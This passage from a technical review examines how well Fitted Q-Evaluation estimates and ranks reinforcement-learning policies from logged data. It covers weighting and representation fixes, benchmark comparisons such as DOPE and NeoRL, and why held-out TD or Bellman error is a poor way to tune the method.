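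Estimating the ratios is the hard part. Many earlier methods needed a second family of functions to test the candidate ratios, and that family had to be rich enough to detect every relevant error. *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) proposes a method, FORE, that doesn't need the second family. It begins with a ratio of 1 everywhere. Each round mixes starting states with logged next states, pairing both with the policy's actions. At a discount of 0.9, the starting states make up 10 percent of the mixture and the next states 90 percent, with each next state weighted by the current ratio of the transition that led to it. A regression then estimates how common each state-action pair is in the mixture relative to the log, and that estimate becomes the new ratio.

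In FORE, moving one step along the policy's path shrinks the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true ratio by the discount factor, and the fitting step also minimises Kullback–Leibler divergence. In FQE, the target step contracts in one measure and the regression minimises error in another. Because FORE uses the same measure in both steps, its model must be able to represent the true ratio but need not be able to represent every intermediate ratio.

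The combined method still depends on coverage. In the two-state problem with only s₁ in the log, the ratio for s₂ does not exist. Van der Laan and Kallus offer a version that counts rewards only until the policy first reaches a state and action outside the log's coverage. If rewards are never negative, the result is a lower bound on the policy's value, apart from estimation errors. The guarantee for the weighted regressions also requires a convex family of functions, meaning that the average of any two functions in the family is also in the family. Ordinary neural networks of fixed size do not meet this requirement.

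With enough data, errors in the ratios matter only when the model can't represent every target, because otherwise any sensible weights lead to the same function. If the model can represent the true Q-function but not every target, these errors have a second-order effect for many model families, because the misfit disappears as the estimates approach the truth.

The researchers first tested the weighting on small problems where they could compute the ratios exactly. Weighted FQE stayed stable, while ordinary FQE converged slowly or diverged. They then used estimated ratios on a continuing version of the pole-balancing task, with 50 logs of 25,000 transitions each. The weighted method did better on 44 of the 50 logs, and the mean absolute error of the estimated policy value fell from 6.000 to 5.148, a modest reduction of 14 percent. The logs were fairly close to the policy, since the effective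 sample size after weighting was about 76 percent of the data.

The pole-balancing test covered one policy, so it gives no direct evidence about ranking. A team with many candidate policies would also have to estimate a separate ratio for each one, including those for which ordinary FQE already converges.

### Learned representations

Another approach is to change what the critic takes as its input. Pavse and Hanna, in *State-Action Similarity-Based Representations for Off-Policy Evaluation*, train a network called an encoder before running FQE. Their method, ROPE, turns each state-action pair into a list of numbers so that pairs with similar futures under the evaluated policy get similar lists. It defines the distance between two pairs by a recursion:

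$$d(x_1,x_2)=|r(x_1)-r(x_2)|+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[d(x'_1,x'_2)\big],$$

where *x′* is the next state together with the policy's action there. The distance is never smaller than the difference between the two true Q-values. FQE then runs on the encoded pairs, so a record of one pair also informs the values of similar ones.

The model is complete when transitions and the policy are deterministic and the encoder groups exactly the pairs at distance zero. All pairs in a group then have the same reward and lead to the same next group, so the target of any function that is constant within groups is also constant within groups. For approximate groups of radius ε, Pavse and Hanna bound the error of the policy's value by 2ε/(1−γ), assuming exact distances and values. This is 200 times the radius at a discount factor of 0.99. A trained encoder only approximates such groups, and Pavse and Hanna leave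 open why it makes FQE more stable.

In the experiments on simulated runners, an error of 1 is as large as the gap in value between the evaluated policy and a random one.

| Log | FQE | FQE with ROPE |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random policy | 0.807 | 0.990 |
| HalfCheetah, medium policy | 0.770 | 0.247 |
| HalfCheetah, half medium and half evaluated policy | 0.374 | 0.078 |
| Walker2D, random policy | Diverged | 0.879 |
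| Walker2D, medium policy | Diverged | 0.462 |
| Walker2D, half medium and half evaluated policy | Diverged | 0.252 |
| Hopper, random policy | Diverged | 0.680 |
| Hopper, medium policy | Diverged | 0.208 |
| Hopper, half medium and half evaluated policy | Diverged | 0.192 |

Plain FQE diverged on Walker2D and Hopper even when half of the million transitions came from the evaluated policy. Doubling its network's capacity did not help. On the two Hopper logs where Pavse and Hanna looked at all runs, no FQE run with the original or larger network got its error below 10, while nearly all runs with ROPE stayed below 2.

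The comparison favours ROPE in one respect, because Pavse and Hanna tried several encoder sizes and distance settings and reported the lowest final error. Nobody could identify the settings that produced it without knowing the policy's true value. Still, ROPE beat plain FQE across a wide range of settings on Walker2D with the medium policy, though it did badly on the random logs. When rewards hardly vary, the distance between any two state-action pairs is small, and the encoder may map them all to nearly the same point.

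Training representations directly for Bellman completeness has been less successful. Jonathan Chang and colleagues had earlier done this for a linear model, but Pavse and Hanna report that it brought little benefit over ordinary FQE in Chang's tests. In Pavse and Hanna's own tests, the method avoided divergence on Walker2D, with errors near 1, but on Hopper it had errors of 61 and 9 on two logs and diverged on the third.

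### Changing the objective

The estimates diverge in the two-state problem because the method fits one side of the Bellman equation while holding the other fixed. Adjusting both sides at once prevents this. The squared gaps are then (*w* − 1.8*w*)² in s₁ and (2*w* − 1.8*w*)² in s₂, and both are smallest at *w* = 0 for any log. When transitions are random, however, adjusting both sides causes the bias described earlier.

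Chen and colleagues measured this trade-off. When the evaluated policy was close to the behaviour policy, the bias was large and FQE did better. When it was far from that policy, adjusting both sides gave competitive estimates and was more stable than FQE and the other methods they tested. No single method would therefore be best for a team ranking both kinds of policy, and scores from different methods would be hard to compare.

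*Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* uses an objective that measures how far the value function is from satisfying the Bellman equation over one step and over two steps, weighting the one-step gap by 1 − α and the two-step gap by α. Looking two steps ahead discounts the estimated future more heavily. Each application of the combined operator multiplies the largest error by at most (1−α)γ + αγ². For a discount factor γ of 0.9, this is 0.9 at α = 0, 0.855 at α = 0.5 and 0.81 at α = 1.

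It also measures the gaps differently, because squaring them would bring back the bias. It multiplies them by test functions of the current state and looks for a value function that makes the averages of these products small. It builds the test functions from predictions of where the state will be one and two steps later, learned on a separate part of the log.

Unlike FQE, this method requires knowing or estimating the probability that the behaviour policy chose each logged action. The two-step part multiplies two probability ratios, which adds noise. The test functions must also be rich enough to reveal the errors that matter, a requirement similar to completeness. In a simulated robot door-opening task, raising α from 0 to 1 cut the squared bias from 0.046 to 0.038 but raised the variance from 0.038 to 0.046. The total error was about 0.084 at both ends and 0.082 at α = 0.5.

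Over 100 repetitions, the method had lower squared errors than FQE on five of six problems. On the robot tap-opening task, the error was 1.96 for FQE and 0.14 for the new method without any two-step part. The best value of α reduced it to 0.12. The two-step part also changed little or nothing on four of the other five problems, so most of the improvement came from the test functions. FQE was far better on the simplest problem, with an error of 0.018 against 0.144. The FQE critics in this study had at most 2,500 training updates, which may have made them less accurate on the robot tasks. The researchers chose the best α using the true errors, and the offline rules they tried did not always find it.

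### Target networks, clipping and normalisation

Most deep versions of FQE include steps that stabilize the critic's training. None of these steps ensures completeness, so the ranking can still be wrong.

A target network does not change whether a round amplifies errors. On the evenly split two-state log, each full regression multiplies *w* by 1.08. If training between copies moves *w* only a tenth of the way to the regression solution, the factor falls to 1.008. After the 2,500 copies that Paine and colleagues used, the initial error has still grown by a factor of about 450 million. Stopping after 20 full rounds limits the growth to a factor of 4.7 but also leaves out most of the later rewards.

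Clipping the targets limits this growth. Suppose rewards on the same log could range from −1 to 1, so that values must lie between −10 and 10. Starting from *w* = 1, the estimates grow until every target reaches the limit of 10, and the regression then settles at *w* = 6. The estimated values are then 6 for s₁ and 12 for s₂, although both true values are 0. Starting from *w* = −1 gives the same numbers with minus signs. In the experiments of Pavse and Hanna, clipping the targets to the range implied by the logged rewards stopped FQE from diverging, but its estimates remained very unstable during training.

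Normalisation rescales each state's features separately, so that no state has much larger features than another. In the two-state problem, it would give both states the feature 1 and the same value, and the factor would be 0.9 for any log. Applying the same invertible linear transformation to every state's features, such as multiplying them all by a constant, would change nothing, because Perdomo and colleagues' condition does not depend on the choice of coordinates.

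Normalisation can also remove information that the critic needs. With rewards of −0.7 in s₁ and 0.2 in s₂, the true values are 1.1 and 2.0, but the normalised model converges to −2.5 for both states when the log is split evenly between them. If the regressions instead weight the states by how often the policy visits them when it starts in s₁, 10 percent and 90 percent, the common value is 1.1, which is correct for that starting state.

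## How well has it ranked policies in deep reinforcement learning?

FQE has ranked simulated policies well when the log covered what the candidates would do. On narrower logs, its rankings have sometimes been no better than chance. Most of the experiments date from 2019 to 2022, and few newer ones compare FQE's rankings with known policy values.

### Early comparisons by error

*Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) compared off-policy evaluation methods on tasks ranging from ones with a small table of states to Atari games, where the policy sees only images of the screen. All the tasks had discrete actions, and the logs contained every action that the evaluated policies might take.

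Researchers still cite this study as evidence that FQE performs well, but it measured only mean squared error, not ranking. Estimates with larger errors can give a better ranking, as in the earlier example of inflated and close estimates.

A year later, Paine and colleagues tested FQE's rankings on tasks with continuous actions. FQE ranked the imitating policies well but had trouble with the D4PG policies on the humanoid tasks.

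### The Deep OPE benchmark

*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) introduced DOPE, a public test of both accuracy and ranking. It supplies logs, between 10 and 96 candidate policies per task, and the candidates' true values, which were obtained by running each policy for at least 1,000 episodes. All the tasks have continuous actions.

The tasks come from two existing collections of offline data, RL Unplugged and D4RL, and the relation between logs and candidates differs between them.

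| | RL Unplugged | D4RL |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the logs | Agents recorded throughout their training, in successful and failed episodes | Random behaviour, human demonstrations, route planners, and partly or fully trained agents |
| Source of the candidates | Four offline algorithms trained on the same log | Mostly snapshots of agents that learned by acting in the simulator |
| Coverage of the candidates | Good | Varies from log to log |

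Fu and colleagues compared two versions of FQE, one with squared loss and one with the distributional critic of Paine and colleagues, with six other methods:

- two learned environment models, one of which is autoregressive, meaning that it predicts the variables of the next state one at a time, each based on those before it
- weighted importance sampling
- a doubly robust estimator that used the squared-loss critic
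- two occupancy-ratio methods

They did not assume that anyone had recorded the behaviour policy's probabilities, so importance sampling had to work with a fitted behaviour model.

#### Candidates trained on the log

On the RL Unplugged tasks, both versions of FQE had a median rank correlation of about 0.7. The autoregressive model did better, with 0.90.

| Task | FQE, squared loss | FQE, distributional | Autoregressive model | Importance sampling |
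|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, swing up | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.91 | −0.23 |
| Cheetah, run | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.74 | −0.01 |
| Finger, turn | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.57 | −0.45 |
| Fish, swim | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.96 | −0.17 |
| Humanoid, run | −0.02 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Walker, stand | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| Walker, walk | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| Robot arm, insert ball | 0.70 | 0.63 | −0.33 | −0.72 |
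| Robot arm, insert peg | −0.48 | −0.23 | 0.47 | −0.25 |
| Median | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.90 | −0.17 |

The two versions of FQE performed very differently, which the medians don't show. The squared-loss version averages 0.48 over the nine tasks and the distributional version 0.64, mainly because the squared-loss version failed on the fish and the humanoid. On the humanoid, its normalised regret@5 was 0.99, on a scale where 0 means the best candidate and 1 the worst, so even the best of its five top-ranked policies was about as bad as the worst in the set. The distributional version had a regret@5 of 0.24 on the same task. Two teams using FQE could therefore choose very different policies, depending on the version they used.

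Fu and colleagues also plotted estimates against true values for tasks where the two leading approaches disagreed. On tasks where the autoregressive model did worse, it gave nearly the same value to every policy. Distributional FQE severely overestimated poor policies on the tasks where it did worse. FQE's failure is more harmful to a team that can try only one policy, because inflated scores steer the team towards a bad policy, whereas nearly equal scores make the choice close to random.

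FQE and the environment models beat importance sampling and the occupancy-ratio methods by wide margins on these tasks. Fu and colleagues suggest that the other methods did worse partly because they usually do best when the log comes from a noisy copy of the evaluated policy, which was not the case here. They also suggest that FQE and the environment models may benefit from network designs and training methods that researchers had already refined on similar control problems.

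#### Candidates and logs from different sources

Rankings were much worse on the D4RL tasks than on RL Unplugged. Fu and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.69 on RL Unplugged and 0.25 on D4RL, but don't state which methods these figures cover. For squared-loss FQE alone, the median rank correlation fell from 0.70 to 0.21.

Coverage can explain only some of the change, because the two collections also differ in their tasks, candidates and rewards. The effect of the log is easier to see within D4RL, where each robot comes with several logs. The D4RL candidates were 11 snapshots from a training run, ranging from random to expert behaviour. The table shows FQE's rank correlation for these candidates on each log for which Fu and colleagues report one.

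| Robot | Random log | Learning up to medium skill | Medium log | Medium and expert log | Expert log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −0.11 | 0.26 | – | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Ant | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.37 | −0.13 |
| Walker2d | 0.21 | −0.19 | −0.09 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Hopper | −0.11 | – | −0.29 | – | −0.33 |

An expert log gave the best ranking for HalfCheetah but the worst for Ant and Hopper. However, the rank correlation of a random ordering of 11 policies has a standard deviation of 0.32, so a difference of 0.2 between two logs is weak evidence that one is better. FQE's rank correlation was negative on ten of the 25 D4RL tasks with reported correlations.

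Squared-loss FQE had the lowest absolute error and regret@1 on D4RL, but importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator ranked the policies slightly better.

| Method | Median absolute error on D4RL | Median rank correlation on D4RL |
|---|---|---|
| FQE, squared loss | 398 | 0.21 |
| Doubly robust | 412 | 0.26 |
| Importance sampling | 604 | 0.23 |

The differences in rank correlation are too small to show that FQE is the worse ranker in general, but they do show that a method with large errors can rank about as well. This is probably because the weighted importance sampling estimate at each step is a weighted average of logged rewards, so it cannot exceed the highest reward logged at that step, while an FQE critic without clipping has no such limit.

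With an expert log of a simulated robot hand moving a ball to a target, FQE had a rank correlation of −0.57 and picked the worst candidate, while importance sampling had a correlation of 0.52 and a regret@1 of 0.18. With an expert log of the hand opening a door, FQE had a correlation of 0.89 and a regret@1 of 0.03. A team could not have known in advance from the logs which ranking to trust, since both logs came from an expert controlling the same hand.

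#### AntMaze

In the AntMaze tasks, a four-legged robot has to walk through a maze and earns a reward only when it reaches a fixed goal. The logs contain walks to many places, so FQE has to join parts of several walks into a route. Fu and colleagues found that no method estimated the values well, and that only importance sampling had a rank correlation consistently above zero.

The quality of FQE's choices varied greatly with the maze. Its regret@1 was 0.93 and 1.00 on the two logs from the largest maze, so it picked one of the worst policies both times. Regret was 0.16 and 0.05 on the two logs from the medium maze, and 0.41 and 0.64 on the two from the smallest. The task is probably difficult because there is a single late reward, whose value has to pass back through one regression for every step of the walk.

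### Narrow logs in NeoRL

When a team trains many policies on its own records and then ranks them, the candidates come from the log, as in RL Unplugged. But the log is usually much narrower than a record of several agents exploring. Qin and colleagues built the NeoRL benchmark to imitate such narrow logs.

They trained an agent in the simulator and kept policies that earned about 25, 50 and 75 percent of the expert's return. For each level, three similar policies, with noise added to 20 percent of their actions, generated training logs of 99, 999 or 9,999 episodes. They then trained policies on each log with seven offline methods under many settings and saved them every 25 rounds, which gave hundreds of candidates per log.

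They tested FQE on the nine logs for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. They rescaled the true returns so that the worst candidate scored 0 and the best scored 1, and used only candidates from the second half of training. The table averages their results over the three skill levels.

| Episodes in the log | Rank correlation | Score of FQE's first choice | Best score among FQE's top five | Average score of all candidates |
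|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | −0.18 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| 999 | −0.08 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| 9,999 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.44 |

The policy FQE ranked first was worse than the average candidate on all nine logs. Picking a policy at random would have given an expected score of 0.43, compared with 0.09 for picking FQE's top-ranked policy. Even the best of FQE's top five was below the average candidate on six of the nine.

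The largest logs gave the best rank correlation but also some of the worst top-ranked policies. With 9,999 episodes, FQE placed good policies above bad ones somewhat more often than not, yet its first choice was nearly the worst in the set. This can happen when FQE greatly overrates a few bad policies, putting them at the top of the list, but ranks the other few hundred in a reasonable order.

The candidate sets contained many bad policies that FQE might overrate. One of the seven methods, MOPO, trains its policies inside a learned model of the environment. Even its best policies on these logs earned between 99 and 1,760, while the best from CQL, a method that lowers its value estimates for unfamiliar actions, earned between 2,015 and 3,950. Paine and colleagues had trouble with a similar mix when they ranked D4PG's policies together with imitation policies.

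Averaging each critic over all logged states instead of starting states probably doesn't explain these results alone, since Paine and colleagues found that the two averages did almost equally well. Qin and colleagues concluded that offline evaluation was hardly better than random selection, and recommended evaluating policies on separate test data.

### Learning to rank from policies with known results

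Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) observe in *Supervised Off-Policy Ranking* that many organisations already know how some policies perform. For instance, a company that recommends products has counted the clicks under every recommendation policy it has deployed. FQE does not use that information.

Their method, SOPR-T, trains a model to score policies:

1. Take a sample of states from the log and group similar states into clusters.
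2. Record the action that the policy would take in each of these states. These state-action pairs describe the policy, whatever its internal design.
3. Encode the pairs within each cluster with one transformer (the network design behind large language models), then combine the clusters with another, and turn the result into a single score.
4. Compare the scores of two policies whose true order is known, and adjust the model so that the better policy scores higher.

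The model does not use the logged rewards or next states. It learns which behaviour is good only from the policies with known results.

Jin and colleagues compared SOPR-T with FQE, an environment model, importance sampling and an occupancy-ratio method on 12 D4RL logs for three simulated robots. For each robot, they used 30 snapshots from one agent's training to supply the known results and another 10 for validation. They ran two tests, each with ten new policies per log.

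| Policies to be ranked | Logs on which SOPR-T had the best rank correlation | Logs on which it had the lowest regret@3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten from three offline algorithms | 5 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Ten other snapshots of the same agent | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

SOPR-T never had a negative rank correlation on the policies from offline algorithms, while FQE and every other method had at least one. But its lead was much smaller on those policies than on the agent's own snapshots. The researchers attribute this to the difference between the policies SOPR-T learned from and those it had to rank, so its advantage may disappear for policies that behave in new ways.

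In this comparison, SOPR-T also uses the known results of 40 policies per robot, which FQE doesn't have. Obtaining these results took 100 trial episodes per policy, or 4,000 per robot. A team able to run that many trials could test the candidates directly instead. The method therefore suits organisations that already have results from other work, and it offers little to a hospital that has never deployed a learned policy. The enterprise workflow mentioned earlier would produce such results as a by-product, since each round of online testing measures the true performance of a few more policies.

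### Discrete and continuous actions

Value-based policies usually choose from a short list of actions, because finding the highest value is then a simple comparison. DOPE and the NeoRL robot have only continuous actions, so their results are indirect evidence about value-based policies. The d3rlpy tutorial describes FQE as more dependable for discrete actions. It offers little evidence beyond its pole-balancing example, but there are good reasons to expect the difference.

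In the sepsis experiment, the random logs contained about 25,000 records for each of the eight treatments, so the critic had fitted many rewards for whichever treatment a policy chose next. When actions are continuous, however, the policy's next action almost never matches a logged one exactly, so nearly every target depends on the critic interpolating or extrapolating from the logged actions.

This matters more when an action has many parts. Suppose that in some state both the log and the policy choose the force in each joint from a bell curve with the same spread, but the policy's average is half a standard deviation higher in every joint. The measure of mismatch used earlier, the average squared density ratio, is e^(*d*/4) for *d* joints:

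| Simulated body | Action dimensions | Average squared ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 1 | 1.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 6 | 4.5 |
| Humanoid | 21 | 191 |
| Robot hand opening a door | 28 | 1,097 |

If values change smoothly, a critic can learn from the outcomes of nearby actions and do better than these ratios imply. That may be why distributional FQE still had a rank correlation of 0.74 on the humanoid. The number of action dimensions doesn't predict failure by itself, since squared-loss FQE had a rank correlation of only 0.10 on the fish, which has five.

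The way policies choose actions adds to the difference. A discrete value-based policy can exploit only errors in the values of the few actions it can choose from, whereas an algorithm like D4PG can follow the critic's errors to actions well outside the logged range.

FQE can rank policies poorly even when actions are discrete, as its weak results on Liu and colleagues' two Atari games showed. Some actions may rarely occur in the important states of an Atari log or a hospital log, and the critic then has to extrapolate, as it does with continuous actions.

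### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Among the newer work, *DT²* (2026) has the clearest test of FQE's rankings, because it computes the true values of the candidate policies in a simulator. The paper is about digital twins, models that simulate a real system so that people can compare plans. It uses FQE both as a baseline and as part of its proposed training method.

For each of six control tasks, the team took six policies from evenly spaced points in one training run. They built the log by running each policy for a fixed number of steps. The table gives rank correlations with the policies' true values, averaged over ten repetitions, for FQE, a twin trained only to predict the next state, and a twin also trained to reproduce FQE's ranking.

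| Task | FQE | Twin trained on transitions | Twin also trained on FQE's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Lunar lander | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Hopper | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Walker | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Cheetah | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Ant | 0.94 | −0.09 | 0.84 |

FQE's correlations were never below 0.76, so it was more consistent than on DOPE. It also beat most of the other methods compared, including MOPO and another method that penalises uncertain predictions, both designed for training policies inside a learned model. MOPO's model had negative correlations on the hopper and the cheetah.

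The conditions were unusually favourable, however. Each candidate generated a sixth of the log, so no state or action could be more than about six times as common under a candidate as in the log. A team with such a log would hardly need FQE, because it could average each candidate's logged returns if the records showed which policy had acted. The test is a useful check of the implementation and shows that FQE works when coverage is good, but it cannot show how FQE ranks policies that nobody has run.

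There are also only six candidate policies. The rank correlation of a random ordering of six policies has a standard deviation of 0.45, and the ten repetitions do not add new policies. The two twin columns show only the best of five network designs for each task.

The robot tests in *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations*, described earlier, measured error, so they are little help in ranking candidate robot controllers. Irpan and colleagues did rank policies on real robots, but they used Soft OPC, not FQE.

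### Hospital records without true values

With clinical records, nobody knows how well the candidate policies would have done, so researchers can only compare one OPE method with another. In 2025, Bansal and Sharma used FQE and weighted importance sampling to score six intensive-care policies on MIMIC-IV, a large public database of electronic health records. The policies had to balance survival against length of stay, and the scoring used 11 different weightings of these two aims.

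The six policies came from behaviour cloning, CQL, a double deep Q-network (DDQN), and three methods that take the desired balance as an input. Two of those three are versions of conservative Pareto Q-learning (CPQL), and the third is a decision transformer, which uses the same kind of network as a language model to generate actions. The table shows the scores when survival and length of stay count equally.

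| Policy | Importance sampling score | Rank | FQE score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 0.883 | 1 | 0.546 | 4 |
| Decision transformer | 0.881 | 2 | 0.575 | 1 |
| Adaptive CPQL | 0.874 | 3 | 0.255 | 6 |
| Conditioned CPQL | 0.714 | 4 | 0.323 | 5 |
| DDQN | 0.664 | 5 | 0.571 | 2 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.475 | 6 | 0.565 | 3 |

The rank correlation between the two methods is −0.09. It is −0.29 when only survival counts and −0.54 when only the length of stay counts. The two methods ranked the same policy first for only two of the 11 weightings, and both times it was the decision transformer.

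Bansal and Sharma conclude that the decision transformer is the most promising approach. FQE ranked it first for seven weightings, but sometimes by a tiny margin, such as 0.573 against 0.572 for DDQN at a survival weight of 0.7. At survival weights of 0.8 or more, FQE ranked DDQN first, while importance sampling ranked it fourth or fifth. DDQN is the most purely value-based of the six, so FQE may be overrating it in the way described earlier. But DDQN may also be the best policy, and importance sampling may be wrong.

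The importance-sampling scores also have problems. CQL's score is 0.883 for every weighting of the two aims, but a fixed policy's score should change with the weighting unless both aims happen to have the same value. The values would naturally match if nearly all the importance weight fell on a few patients who did equally well on both measures. Some other scores have very wide intervals, such as the decision transformer's, which is 0.621 wide when only survival counts.

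Behaviour cloning gives the best clue about which method is at fault. A policy that imitates the doctors should earn about what they earned, and anyone with the records can calculate that average. The cloned policy should also be the easiest to evaluate, yet when only the length of stay counts, importance sampling gives it 0.904 and FQE gives it 0.601, both with intervals no wider than 0.005. If the doctors' average is close to 0.9, FQE is the method at fault, and its ranking of the other five policies would deserve little trust.

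Even if the two methods had agreed, that would have been only moderate evidence that the ranking was right, because unrecorded differences between patients can bias both.

### FQE as a stand-in for the truth

*DT²* treats FQE's ranking of policies as the correct one when training its twins. A twin trained only to predict the next state accurately may use its capacity on variables that don't affect the choice between policies. To prevent this, *DT²* runs FQE on every candidate policy and adds a term to the training loss that penalises the twin for ordering pairs of policies differently from FQE.

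For policies *i* and *j*, let Δ be the difference between their FQE scores and Δ̂ the difference between their values in the twin's simulations. The added term is

$$1-\text{average over pairs of }\;\tanh(\Delta/\alpha)\,\tanh(\hat\Delta/\alpha),$$

where α sets how large a difference must be to count fully. The product is positive when the twin and FQE agree on the order of the two policies and negative when they disagree. In the control tasks, this term had a weight of 0.1 in the total loss, and the usual prediction error had a weight of 0.9.

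The result is informative because the researchers checked the twins in the simulators against the policies' true values, not against FQE. Across six tasks and five network designs, the average rank correlation rose from 0.45 to 0.66 and the average regret fell from 4.08 to 1.88, while the prediction error rose by 17 percent. So FQE's rankings contained information about the true order that the ordinary twins lacked.

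In a cancer simulator with five treatment plans, the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.64. That comparison covers only the two twins, so it does not show how much of the remaining error came from FQE's ranking and how much from the twin.

In a real hospital, the team would have no true values to check against. They could measure only how well the twin agrees with FQE, which the training loss directly rewards. A high correlation would therefore show that the training had worked, but not that the ranking was right. The twin couldn't independently check FQE's scores either, because it learned its order from them. During training, its simulations also stop after a set number of steps and add FQE's estimate of everything that follows, so FQE's errors enter a second time.

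The loss makes FQE's worst mistakes especially influential. The weight of a pair depends on tanh(Δ/α), which is 0.10 for a difference of 0.1 and 0.995 for a difference of 3 when α is 1, the value used in the control tasks. Small differences, which are often noise, count for little. But when FQE severely overrates a poor policy, as Fu and colleagues observed, that policy has a large positive difference from every other candidate. If FQE ranks the worst of six policies first, five of the 15 pairs are in the wrong order, and all five can have nearly full weight.

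The twin's simulated patients would then tend to recover under the worst plan. A doctor reviewing those simulations could find them more convincing than an FQE score alone, although they contain the same mistake. The researchers acknowledge that a twin may reproduce FQE's errors when the log covers the candidates poorly, and suggest that future versions ignore pairs whose FQE scores are unreliable.

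## How can its settings and errors be checked offline?

Teams use FQE to choose the settings of other algorithms, but it has its own: the regression model and its size, the learning rate, the number of iterations and the regularisation (any penalty that keeps the fitted function simple). These settings can't be compared on held-out labels, as in supervised learning, because that would require the policy's true Q-function, which is unknown. Miyaguchi (2022), in *Hyperparameter Selection Methods for Fitted Q-Evaluation with Error Guarantee*, points out that if another method is used to tune FQE, that method must be tuned too, and that there is no obvious reason why this should be easier.

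### How much the settings matter

Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, ran FQE with two configurations on each of two simulated problems, one about balancing a bicycle and the other about a mobile-health programme. They recorded the average true value, on a scale from 0 to 1, of the three policies that FQE ranked highest.

| Problem | Model inside FQE | Value of FQE's top three |
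|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | Random forest, minimum node size 625 | 0.239 |
| Bicycle | Random forest, minimum node size 5 | 0.878 |
| Mobile health | Quadratic, heavily regularised | 0 |
| Mobile health | Quadratic, not regularised | 0.984 |

So the same method on the same log could give almost the best result or the worst. In three of the four runs, FQE ranked highest the candidate trained with the same configuration as FQE. A critic of the same design probably repeats the candidate's errors, as happened exactly in the tabular case.

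The same bias may explain FQE's results on Atari games. Zitovsky and colleagues gave FQE the small network of the original DQN. FQE usually ranked candidates with small networks above those with deeper ones, although the best candidates on three of the four games had deep networks.

*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) explains why FQE is so sensitive to its settings. The network has to generalise to unlogged next actions during training as well as afterwards, so a setting that makes it generalise slightly worse affects every later target.

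### Why held-out TD error picks the wrong critic

The most tempting check is to take some held-out transitions and compute each critic's average squared TD error. This works badly because the next state is random. For a critic *Q*, let 𝒯*Q* be its exact next target, as in the definition of Bellman completeness. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a)-r-\gamma Q(s',\pi(s')))^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(Q-\mathcal{T}Q)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(r+\gamma Q(s',\pi(s'))\mid s,a)\big].$$

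The first term on the right is the mean squared Bellman error, which is zero for the true Q-function. The second is the variance of the target, which is larger when the critic gives very different values to the possible next states, even if those differences are real.

Suppose every patient begins in the same state and moves, with equal probability, to a good state, where the reward is 1 at every step forever, or a bad state, where it is always 0. The first step gives no reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the true values are 10 in the good state, 0 in the bad state and 4.5 at the start. The log holds ten transitions per patient, one from the start and nine from the state that follows.

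At the start, the true Q-function predicts 4.5 while the target is either 9 or 0, so the squared error is 20.25. Its error is zero everywhere else, so the average over the log is 2.03. A critic that outputs 0 everywhere is wrong by 1 on every transition from the good state and right on all the others, so its average squared error is only 0.45. The TD error therefore ranks a critic that values the policy at 0 above the true Q-function, which values it at 4.5, and more data would only make that ranking more certain.

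The variance term disappears when rewards, transitions and the policy are all deterministic. Zitovsky and colleagues found that selecting policies by squared TD error gave good results on the bicycle problem, which has little noise, but much worse results on the noisy mobile-health problem.

The loss from FQE's last regression is a poor score for comparing configurations, because each configuration produces its own targets. A configuration whose values have barely moved from zero has easy targets and a low loss. Within one iteration, however, the targets are fixed, so held-out loss is a sound way to decide, for example, when to stop training the network in that iteration.

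### Small Bellman errors with large value errors

Removing the variance term leaves the true Bellman error, which can still mislead. Fujimoto and colleagues write it in terms of the value error Δ, the difference between the critic and the true Q-function:

$$(Q-\mathcal{T}Q)(s,a)=\Delta(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(s',\pi(s'))\big].$$

If a critic is too high by 100 everywhere and the discount factor is 0.99, its Bellman error is 100 − 99 = 1. A critic that is too high by 1 in a random half of the states and too low by 1 in the rest also has an average absolute Bellman error of about 1, although its value error is a hundred times smaller. In general, at this discount factor, an average absolute Bellman error of 1 can occur with an average absolute value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100, where both averages are over the states and actions that the policy visits.

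Gaps in the log make this worse. If the policy reaches a state-action pair that the log lacks, a critic can assign that pair any value, adjust the values leading up to it to match, and still have zero Bellman error on every logged transition.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters on five simulated robots. For each robot, they evaluated an expert policy using logs from increasingly noisy copies of it. Because the simulator is deterministic, the TD error and the Bellman error are the same. They compared FQE with the method that adjusts both sides of the Bellman equation at once. The table shows three of their logs. The noise level is both the chance of a random action and the spread of the noise added to the other actions. Value errors are fractions of the average true value.

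| Log | Bellman error, both sides adjusted | Value error, both sides adjusted | Bellman error, FQE | Value error, FQE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, noise 0.1 | 2.02 | 0.36 | 1,376 | 0.13 |
| Hopper, noise 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.63 | 170 | 0.22 |
| Humanoid, noise 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 484 | 0.10 |

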